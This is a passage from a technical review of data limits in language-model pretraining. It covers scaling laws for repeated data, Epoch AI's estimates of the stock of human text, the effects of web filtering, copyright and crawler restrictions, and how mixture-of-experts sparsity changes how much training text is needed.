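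The simple version explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among their multi-epoch runs, while Muennighoff's formula explained 58 percent. On Muennighoff's own multi-epoch runs, the simple version explained 94 percent and Muennighoff's formula explained 84 to 87 percent.

Lovelace and colleagues also refitted R* in the older formula and obtained 7.8 for their standard runs and 23.8 for Muennighoff's. The estimated value of four epochs changes little, at 3.5U with the first value and 3.8U with the second. The ceiling, however, is 8.8U with the first and 24.8U with the second, so the figure of 16U is a poor guide to the maximum value of repeated data.

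#### More epochs or a larger model

Above a certain compute budget, the new law also shifts the recommendation towards a larger model trained for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model recommended by each formula, using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
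|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

With half as much compute, the models chosen using the two older formulas had reached perplexities of 18.95 and 18.65. Doubling the compute and following the same formulas made the results worse.

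Lovelace and colleagues traced the earlier advice to Muennighoff and colleagues' constants for new text, which came from another team's runs. These constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, and the discount on excess parameters had mostly compensated for the poor fit. With constants fitted to the right runs, the discount almost vanished and the formula favoured larger models. This reanalysis does not explain why the smaller model did better in Muennighoff's direct test with 25 billion tokens. That test used far more compute than any run by Lovelace and colleagues, so the best split at large scale remains uncertain.

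#### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is a common way to limit overfitting. It shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep supporting it. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007. The stronger setting made models worse when all the text was new, so it helps only with enough repetition.

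The following results are for 250 million unique tokens, with the model size and number of epochs that their law favoured for each setting.

| Compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, usual weight decay | Perplexity, stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |

With the usual training setting, the last doubling of compute brought no improvement. This is a small data wall, and changing that one setting moved it. Lovelace and colleagues did not test models above 5 billion parameters, so they could not confirm that their exponents hold for the largest models.

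### When repeats lose half their value

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens directly instead of inferring it from a fitted law. For each multi-epoch run, they found how many new tokens the same model would have needed to reach the same loss. In their main experiment, they trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 epochs, using 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter.

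A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The value fell in later epochs, and fastest in short training runs. Averaged over eight epochs, a repeated token was worth nothing or less in runs with 5 training tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 new tokens in runs with 300. The average value dropped to half a new token after four to five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. Under Muennighoff's formula with an R* of 15, that drop would take about 25 epochs.

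Four epochs also look somewhat less favourable in these measurements than in Muennighoff's formula. With 1 billion unique tokens, the average repeated token in a four-epoch run was worth 0.81 new tokens for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with about 1 billion. Four epochs were therefore worth 3.4U for the smaller model and 2.8U for the larger one, compared with 3.7U in the formula. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which probably made repetition look worse than it would in a well-tuned run.

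Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of new text, depends mainly on the quantity

z = R N/U.

This is the same combination as in Lovelace's law. The extra loss was about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. The formula helps reconcile the earlier studies. Four epochs with 20 training tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6 and an extra loss of only about 0.01. A small subset that a model processes 100 times has a very large z of its own, but the extra loss rises more slowly with z for such subsets than it does when the whole collection is repeated.

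Whether larger models tolerate less repetition depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with them. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number for web text stayed close to 4. A developer who has run out of new text but keeps building larger models is in the first situation. These results come from dense models, and it is unclear whether the size of a mixture-of-experts model should be measured by all its parameters or only the active ones.

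#### The best use of a fixed amount of text

In Chai and Xiong's fit, the best plan for a fixed amount of text was to increase model size and epochs together. For 500 million unique tokens, the loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, any use of additional compute beyond that point made the model worse.

Lovelace and colleagues got their best result from the same number of tokens by training a much larger model, with 2.5 billion parameters, for four epochs with strong weight decay. That model processed less than one token per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's main experiment started at five tokens per parameter. The apparent limit at 164 million parameters therefore comes partly from the range of ratios tested and the training method. Combining strong weight decay with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, can move the limit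 further.

#### The order and kind of text

The order of the repeats also matters. Processing each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

Some kinds of text can also be repeated more times than others before the loss starts to rise. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources. By epoch 16, the loss on GitHub code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. Using the same epoch limit for every source in a training mixture would therefore repeat code too often or books too rarely.

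### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers often have plenty of general web text but little in a particular language or subject. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In their main experiment, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with abundant English text and measured the loss on German.

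The best number of passes over the German text grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far more than is best when a model repeats its entire training set. For a model with 539 million parameters and 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German was 1.9 percent, or about 20 passes in a training run of about 54 billion tokens. Sedova and colleagues attribute this higher tolerance for repetition to the steady supply of new English text, which limits overfitting. Larger models overfitted the German text sooner but still reached a lower loss on it.

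These results are consistent with Chai and Xiong's finding that every mixture with repeated text was worse than the same amount of new text from the same source. Sedova and colleagues had no more German text available, so they compared many repeats of German text with fewer repeats and more English text.

Their law counts each general token in full, applies a discount like Muennighoff's only to the scarce text, and adds a small penalty that rises with the share of scarce text in the mixture. For the typical run, using the law to choose the mixture wasted 26 percent of the training tokens compared with the best mixture they found, while treating repeats as new text wasted 88 percent. The law was less convincing at predicting the loss of a larger model. It explained 65 percent of the variation for German, against 59 percent for a formula that ignores repetition.

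Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating a small, excellent collection with using a larger one of somewhat lower quality. The small collection was the top 1 percent of web documents, as rated by a quality filter, and the larger one was the rest of the top 10 percent. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the small collection and 2.33 with the larger one. For short runs, a stricter filter did better. The best quality cutoff therefore changes as training runs grow, and strict filtering can create a data shortage that a looser filter would avoid.

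Developers can use this approach for Wikipedia, mathematics or a small language as long as they have other text to mix in. It helps much less once general web text also runs short.

### Do large collections already repeat themselves?

The largest web collections contain the same ideas many times in different words. A news story that appears once in a small sample of the web may appear in hundreds of versions in a sample 1,000 times larger. The first pass over 15 trillion tokens may therefore already include a lot of repetition, and further passes might be worth less than the small experiments suggest.

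However, new web text would also cover mostly familiar ideas. D' compares repeated text with new text, so hidden repetition lowers D' only if it reduces the value of repeats more than the value of new text. It might, because new text can contain rare facts that are missing from the old collection. But a second pass can also help a model learn a rare fact that appeared only once in the first pass and was not retained. It is unclear from reasoning alone which effect is stronger.

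Some evidence supports the objection. Across Chai and Xiong's seven sources, the loss rose more by epoch 16 when the text was more predictable and compressible. It rose most on code, which is full of copied and standard passages. But compressibility mainly reflects repeated wording, so this is only indirect evidence about repeated ideas. Chai and Xiong also cite *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which examines how overlap in meaning relates to repeated passes over a limited collection. If larger models are better at recognizing when differently worded passages are equivalent, repeated ideas could matter more as models grow.

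Other results point the other way. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a more narrowly filtered collection of educational pages, and found almost the same overfitting constant, 0.022 instead of 0.023. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports the claim in its title with a theoretical analysis of linear regression, which is much simpler than language modeling and has no counterpart to two passages that express the same idea in different words.

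In the closest available test, Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to the model, using collections of about 58 million to 3 billion tokens. If hidden repetition quickly made extra epochs less useful, the best number of epochs should have fallen as the collections grew. It stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for web text, with no strong decline, but fell from 3.1 to 2.5 for code. The effect may be real for highly repetitive material and weak for ordinary web pages, but the largest collection was about 5,000 times smaller than 15 trillion tokens.

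Under Muennighoff's formula with its original values, four epochs count as 3.7U, which is enough text for a compute-optimal budget about 14 times larger than U alone would support. If hidden repetition halved the value of every repeat, four epochs would count as 2.4U, enough for a budget about 6 times larger.

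## How much human text there is (2022 to 2026)

How far repetition can extend a training set depends on how much text there is to repeat. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes text that is too poor to train on and counts the rest several times because developers can repeat it.

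### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues built the estimate in five steps.

1. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach, and estimated that it holds 250 billion pages. The 95 percent interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. They took the amount of text on an average page from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It rose from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, and they used 7,000.
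3. They assumed four bytes of text per token.
4. They kept 10 to 40 percent of the text as good enough for training.
5. They multiplied the result by three to five to allow for repeated passes.

The central values in the first three steps multiply to about 440 trillion tokens. The published median for the indexed web is 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The median is probably higher because it comes from a simulation over the full ranges, and the range for the number of pages extends much further above its central value than below it. The page count is the weakest input. The team estimates that Google's index could differ from the true indexed web by a factor of two to five.

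As a check, they estimated how much people write. They put the text uploaded in 2024 at 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens, based on user statistics from large platforms. They then scaled this by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes pages that search engines cannot reach, so it serves as an upper limit on the indexed web.

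#### The adjustment for quality

The range of 10 to 40 percent is a judgement based on two experiments with web text. In one, RefinedWeb, a filtered collection, left out about 30 percent of the text as poor and still gave better results than collections assembled by hand. In the other, earlier cleaning had cut the raw crawl to a fifth, and models did best when researchers discarded half of what remained, leaving 10 percent of the original.

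If 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens are usable, there are 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens of usable text. Changing the usable fraction would change the final estimate by the same factor.

#### The adjustment for repetition

Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of passes over the data and waste a lot of compute.

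The 300 trillion tokens therefore already include repetition, so multiplying them by four epochs counts the benefit of repetition twice. Dividing by three to five gives 60 trillion to 100 trillion unique tokens, which is the value of U to use in the formulas for repeated text. For example, under Muennighoff's formula, four epochs over 80 trillion unique tokens are equivalent to 296 trillion new tokens. An estimate that assumes text remains useful beyond five passes should also start from the number of unique tokens.

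### When training would use it all

The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of training sets in two ways and weighted them equally. One projection extended the historical trend of about 2.4 times a year. The other used forecasts of compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. It follows a similar path until about 2030 and grows more slowly afterwards.

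The stock grows far more slowly, by 0 to 10 percent a year in their model. In the median case, training datasets reach the size of the stock in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute. The 80 percent interval for when the stock is fully used is 2026 to 2032.

The forecast depends less on the size of the stock than the wide range suggests. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 1,000 trillion are enough for 3 × 10²⁹. A tenfold error in the stock therefore changes the compute it can support by a factor of 100. But training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year, so that error moves the forecast date by only about three years.

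The date also depends on developers' choices. Training on five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal moves it up to 2027, and training on a hundred times as many moves it up to 2025. Developers can also do the opposite, holding the text at 300 trillion tokens and enlarging only the model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate with the Chinchilla formula that the gains from this level off at about the improvement that a hundred times more compute would bring if spent optimally.

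#### Why the 2022 forecast was earlier

An earlier version of the analysis, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave a much nearer date. It counted only English text and separated high-quality from low-quality text. It projected that training would exhaust the high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and the low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Even so, it estimated only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

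In 2022, the team had defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave about 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated sources, and web text is far more plentiful, so the estimate rose about fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

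Both corrections came from revising how useful existing text is for training, rather than from finding more text. By 2024, Llama 3 had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the old figure. Similar corrections could still raise or lower the estimate, because researchers disagree about how useful repeated text is and how much to filter.

### The Common Crawl pool and what filters leave

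*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a direct count for one large part of the web. Its dataset, DCLM-Pool, contains the text extracted from everything in Common Crawl from before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Common Crawl visits many pages more than once, so the pool contains less distinct text than this total implies.

Very little of the pool reaches a typical training set. To build DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues first applied RefinedWeb's filtering rules to remove spam, non-English pages and pages full of repeated lines. Then they removed duplicates. Finally, they used a simple classifier to score each remaining document by how closely it resembled answers from an instruction dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept the top tenth.

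This left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured the share of a small random sample that passes each kind of filter. The last column applies these shares to the full pool.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Out of 240 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 121 trillion |
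| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% | 109 trillion |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 68 trillion |
| RefinedWeb rules | Documents that pass these and similar tests | 13% | 31 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best-scoring tenth of those, without duplicates | 2.1% | 5 trillion |

The last figure is higher than the 3.8 trillion tokens in the real collection, probably because a small sample contains few duplicates to remove. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33 percent of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the crawl and 83 percent of one built from 20 times as much. If 83 percent holds for the whole collection, only about 650 billion of its 3.8 trillion tokens are clearly distinct.

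Removing all near-duplicates may not be right, however, because widely copied documents tend to be good. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from DCLM-Baseline. The model trained on a random selection scored 42.2 percent on MMLU, compared with 28.5 percent for one trained on a selection that gave every document equal weight regardless of its number of copies.

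The estimated stock depends heavily on how much text a filter keeps. If developers could use only 1.6 percent of the indexed web, its 510 trillion tokens would shrink to 8 trillion, or 24 trillion to 40 trillion after the allowance for repetition. With RefinedWeb's 13 percent, the range would be 200 trillion to 330 trillion, close to Epoch's 300 trillion. The comparison is rough because the crawl's repeat visits lower its yield, but Epoch's figure clearly depends on much looser filtering than DCLM-Baseline's.

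DCLM-Baseline alone would not be enough for the largest training runs. Four passes over it train a model about as well as 14 trillion new tokens would, which is the compute-optimal amount for a dense model trained with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run.

### Does strict filtering waste text?

When compute is the limit, strict filtering improves results. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. The models averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks when the filter kept the top 10 percent of documents, 39.8 when it kept the top 15 percent and 38.7 when it kept the top 20 percent. None of these runs came close to using up the available text, so the stricter filter only raised the quality of the training tokens.

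At larger scales, a developer has to choose between repeating a small, good collection and using a larger, weaker one. Fang and colleagues compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with one epoch of RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. The repeated DCLM-Baseline runs scored higher on the same 22 tasks at every compute budget they tested, as long as they used stronger weight decay for those runs. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, ten epochs scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. One epoch of new DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550, so repetition lowered the score, but by less than using RefinedWeb did.

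Mohri and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion by removing the limit on compute. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool. They trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of these samples, for as many epochs as were useful, and compared the lowest loss each version could reach regardless of compute.

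On the 670-million-token sample, unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions in the table above. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing so. One possible explanation is that a large enough model can handle bad text in parts of the network that do not interfere with what it learns from good text.

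They extended the idea by adding junk documents, with all their words in random order, to the sample. These harmed small models, but after about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most amounts of this material than without it. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. Fluent but false text should do more harm, but when the team searched the crawl for pages related to four MMLU subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

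#### How much compute it takes

The amount of training needed before unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb rises quickly with the size of the collection. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three epochs on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. This happened sooner with larger models.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, first by fixing the ratio at 600 tokens per parameter and then by fixing the number of epochs at four. Both methods put the crossing near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest run so far and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

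The two methods agree less closely than they seem to. By the 6ND formula, a budget of 10³⁰ FLOP at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with 17 trillion parameters, using about 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same budget would train a model with about ten times as many parameters, or 170 trillion. Both runs are far larger than the experiments, which covered only dense models and collections of at most 10 billion tokens.

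The results conflict less than the papers' titles and conclusions suggest. Fang's team held the number of training tokens fixed and measured task scores, while Mohri's team allowed unlimited training and mainly measured loss. Fang's team also expected that, once data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. Sedova's team saw the same pattern in their smaller experiments.

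A single figure for usable text is therefore misleading, since a developer with a modest compute budget should use a few trillion tokens of the pool, while one with far more compute could benefit from tens of trillions. The extra text makes the data wall less abrupt, but it is lower in quality and requires larger models and longer training to use.

### What adds to the supply

Better extraction can add good text without any new pages. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, which many older collections used. When Li and colleagues instead extracted text from the original pages with better software, the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the text rose from 20.7 to more than 24.

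PDF files are another source, since most web collections leave them out. In September 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released FinePDFs, with about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages. FinePDFs is almost as large as DCLM-Baseline, but adds only 3 to 5 percent to the 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens that Epoch's estimate implies.

Text in other languages adds to the supply. In Mohri's sample, the English filter removed nearly 72 percent of the raw text. Most of that was presumably in other languages, although some was spam or too garbled to classify. Epoch's 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes text in other languages because it starts from the whole indexed web, so a developer who trains mainly on English has fewer tokens available.

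Private text is the largest unused reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half at the current rate of growth. They thought such use was unlikely because it would gravely violate users' privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and competing companies control different parts of it.

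Licensing gives developers smaller amounts of text with fewer legal problems. Fortune (2024) reported that AI companies were paying for access to Reddit posts and news articles. Paying people to write new text is feasible only for special purposes. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

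### What closes it off

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl follows these requests. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied the websites behind C4, the collection that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Within about a year, owners had fully restricted AI crawlers' access to roughly 5 percent of all C4 tokens and more than a quarter of the tokens from its most important, actively maintained sites, which are the sources developers most want.

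In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking mainly affects text that people have yet to write, because it does not remove pages from existing archives such as DCLM-Pool. It also does not stop a crawler that ignores robots.txt and gets past technical barriers.

Copyright law can also affect text that developers already hold. In June 2025, a US district judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that training could be unlawful if a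 model's output damaged the market for the original works. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorized.

None of these decisions came from an appeals court, so the law could still change. So far, the American rulings allow developers to buy and scan books, which makes book text more expensive but still available. At 100,000 words each, the 500,000 books in the settlement would contain about 67 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the usable unique text in Epoch's estimate. A broad ruling against training on copyrighted web pages would matter far more, because such pages make up most of the stock.

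### "Peak data"

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and argued that training on ever more internet text would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He gave no estimate of how much text was left.

The comparison with fuel is only partly apt, since training on text does not use it up. But Sutskever's central point agrees with Epoch's model, in which training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and the web by at most 10 percent. They differ on timing, since six months earlier Epoch had given 2028 as its median date for when training sets would use all the available text, and had estimated that up to 30 times as much text was still available as the largest training sets contained. If Sutskever meant only text that passes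 strict filters, he could be right about the present without contradicting that estimate.

The phrase has since spread, often with Epoch's dates. Data Stewards, for example, describes a section of the AI Index report that covers concern about "peak data" and projections that data will run out between 2026 and 2032. That is the interval from Epoch's 2024 forecast, so it is not independent support.

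Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, repeats the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens without a new count. It puts the growth of training sets at 2.7 times a year, slightly faster than before. Epoch AI thinks training could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027, but it expects developers to have enough data of all kinds until 2030 because they can also train on images, video and synthetic data.

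## How sparsity changes the amount of data needed (2025 to 2026)

Forecasts of when text will run out often assume 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that comes from dense models. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, mixture-of-experts models did best with several times more tokens per active parameter, but whether they need more text in total depends on the compute budget. To match a dense model's loss, a sparse model needs roughly as many tokens but several times less compute. If the developer instead spends the dense model's full budget on a sparse model, the best number of tokens roughly doubles, at least at the scale of the experiments.

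### The experiments by Abnar and colleagues

Abnar and colleagues trained models at seven levels of sparsity, with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 or 98 percent of the experts inactive for each token. They used five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and left out the sparsest level at the largest budget. They trained on RedPajama, an open text dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

They used equal-compute curves, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for dense models, but drew one for each level of sparsity at each compute budget. Each curve plots loss against the number of active parameters, and its lowest point gives the best model size and number of tokens.

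At every budget, as sparsity rose, the best model had a lower loss, fewer active parameters and more training tokens. The table compares dense models with 1:20 models, in which 95 percent of the experts are inactive. The token counts are calculated from the best model sizes that Abnar and colleagues list.

| Compute (FLOP) | Dense: parameters | Dense: tokens | 1:20: active parameters | 1:20: tokens | Increase in tokens | Increase in tokens per active parameter |
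|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 330 million | 15 billion | 189 million | 26 billion | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 509 million | 20 billion | 263 million | 38 billion | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
| 10²⁰ | 658 million | 25 billion | 339 million | 49 billion | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 billion | 38 billion | 608 million | 82 billion | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 57 billion | 1.3 billion | 128 billion | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |

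The last column is the square of the one before it, because the compute is fixed.

These results assume that the developer can store as many parameters as the best model requires. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best 1:20 model had 21 billion parameters in total, compared with 2.9 billion for the dense one. When Abnar and colleagues held the total fixed instead, too much sparsity made the model worse, because it left too few active parameters. The best level of sparsity rose with the total number of parameters and generally fell as the compute budget grew. (One summary in the paper states that it rises with the budget, which contradicts the paper's own analysis.)

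### The fitted law

Abnar and colleagues also added sparsity to the Chinchilla formula:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e.

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of inactive experts. The c term depends only on sparsity, and the d term lets the effect of sparsity vary with model size.

| a | α | b | β | c | λ | d | δ | γ | e |
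|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,612.5 | 0.5962 | 5,455.67 | 0.3954 | 0.4598 | −0.1666 | 17.26 | 0.1603 | 0.1595 | 0.94 |

Because λ is negative, the c term shrinks as sparsity rises, from 0.46 in a dense model to 0.26 in a 1:32 model. The d term grows as sparsity rises, so making a model sparser without enlarging it can raise the loss.

The team fitted the formula without the models at 98 percent sparsity, then tested it on them. The mean squared error was 0.0058 on those models, compared with 0.00056 on the models used for fitting. The formula is therefore less reliable for very sparse models, which matter most for the argument about text.

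### Checking the factors of three and six

According to Nesov's summary of these results, a 1:8 model needs about 3 times less compute than a dense model to reach the same loss, and a 1:32 model needs 6 to 7 times less. This saving is called the compute multiplier. Nesov also estimates that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about 3 times higher than for a dense model at 1:8 and 6 times higher at 1:32.

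The fitted law broadly supports the compute multipliers. It predicts a loss of 2.27 for the best dense model trained with 10²¹ FLOP. If experts hold about 80 percent of the active parameters, as the sizes of the best models imply, a 1:8 model reaches this loss with 3.7 times less compute and a 1:32 model with 7.0 times less.

The increases in tokens per active parameter hold only at the largest budgets. Abnar and colleagues did not train models at exactly 1:8 or 1:32, but interpolating between their sparsity levels gives the following estimates.

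| Compute (FLOP) | Increase at 1:8 | Increase at 1:32 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 times | 4.9 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.9 times | 4.9 times |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 times | 6.2 times |
| 10²¹ | 3.4 times | about 6.5 times |

The last figure for 1:32 is an extrapolation from the 1:20 model, because there was no 98 percent model at that budget.

The increase grows with compute mainly because the best ratio for dense models fell from 46 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget to 20 at the largest. The ratio for 1:20 models fell less, from 139 to 99. Hoffmann and colleagues found a nearly constant ratio for dense models, so part of this trend may be specific to these experiments.

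The fitted law also differs from the curves on how to divide a compute budget. At 10²¹ FLOP, the law implies only 1.4 times as many tokens for a 1:32 model as for a dense one, while the curves suggest about 2.5 times. The curves are better evidence on this point because they directly compare different divisions of the same budget. Abnar and colleagues fitted the law to compute-optimal models, which provide little information about the effects of other divisions.

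### Equal loss and equal compute

A simple model explains why the compute multiplier and the increase in tokens per active parameter are similar. Suppose sparsity makes each active parameter as useful as g parameters in a dense model and changes nothing else.

1. A sparse model with N active parameters then has the same loss as a dense model with gN parameters, if both train on the same D tokens.
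2. Training the sparse model takes 6ND operations and training the dense one takes 6gND, so the sparse model needs g times less compute.
3. The number of tokens is the same, but the sparse model has g times fewer active parameters, so it has g times more tokens per active parameter.
4. If the developer spends the dense model's full budget C on a sparse model, the result is as good as a dense model trained with gC. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, that takes √g times as many tokens.

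Nesov applied this reasoning to Llama 3 405B, a dense Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With g equal to 6, an equally good 1:32 model would have about 70 billion active parameters and 2 trillion in total. Training it would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵, but would need the same 15 trillion tokens.

| | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
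|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, dense | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 37 |
| 1:32 model, equal loss | about 70 billion | about 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | about 220 |
| 1:32 model, equal compute | about 165 billion | about 4 trillion | 37 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | about 220 |

The sparse model in the middle row uses less compute but just as much text. In the last row, the developer uses the saved compute to train a better model, and the best number of tokens rises by √6, or about 2.4 times. Tokens per active parameter rise sixfold in both cases, so this ratio alone does not show whether a developer needs more text.

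g only approximately matches the measured ratios. If a 1:32 model needs 6 to 7 times less compute than a dense model with the same loss, and its best ratio is 3.8 to 6.5 times higher, it needs between 0.74 and 1.04 times as much text. At best, it saves about a quarter of the text.

#### Keeping the text fixed

A developer with only 15 trillion tokens could also keep 405 billion active parameters and add experts. Compute would stay the same, apart from routing and communication overhead, and the larger total parameter count should lower the loss.

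The corrected Chinchilla formula, again with g equal to 6, gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Training the 165-billion-parameter model on 37 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.0207 compared with Llama, while keeping 405 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens lowers it by 0.0205.

This is partly because Llama already had more tokens per parameter than the formula recommends. Starting from exactly the recommended ratio, a sparse model with no extra text would still achieve about 87 percent of the possible improvement, so moderate departures from the compute-optimal amount of text reduce performance only slightly.

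However, at 1:32 sparsity this model would have about 10 trillion total parameters, five times as many as the sparse model that matches Llama. It would also cost more to run than either of the other sparse models. The calculation also assumes that g remains 6 when a model is trained on far fewer tokens per active parameter than is optimal. Abnar and colleagues' compute-optimal comparisons do not establish this.

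### A law with the opposite trend

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) also found that models with more experts need more tokens per active parameter. Its results differ from those of Abnar and colleagues on what happens as compute grows.

They trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 5 billion in total. The models had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 experts per layer and used one of them for each token, so a model with 32 experts is a 1:32 model. All of the text came from FineWeb-Edu. For each number of experts, their law has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, but the constants change:

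| Experts | Loss from limited model size | Loss from limited text |
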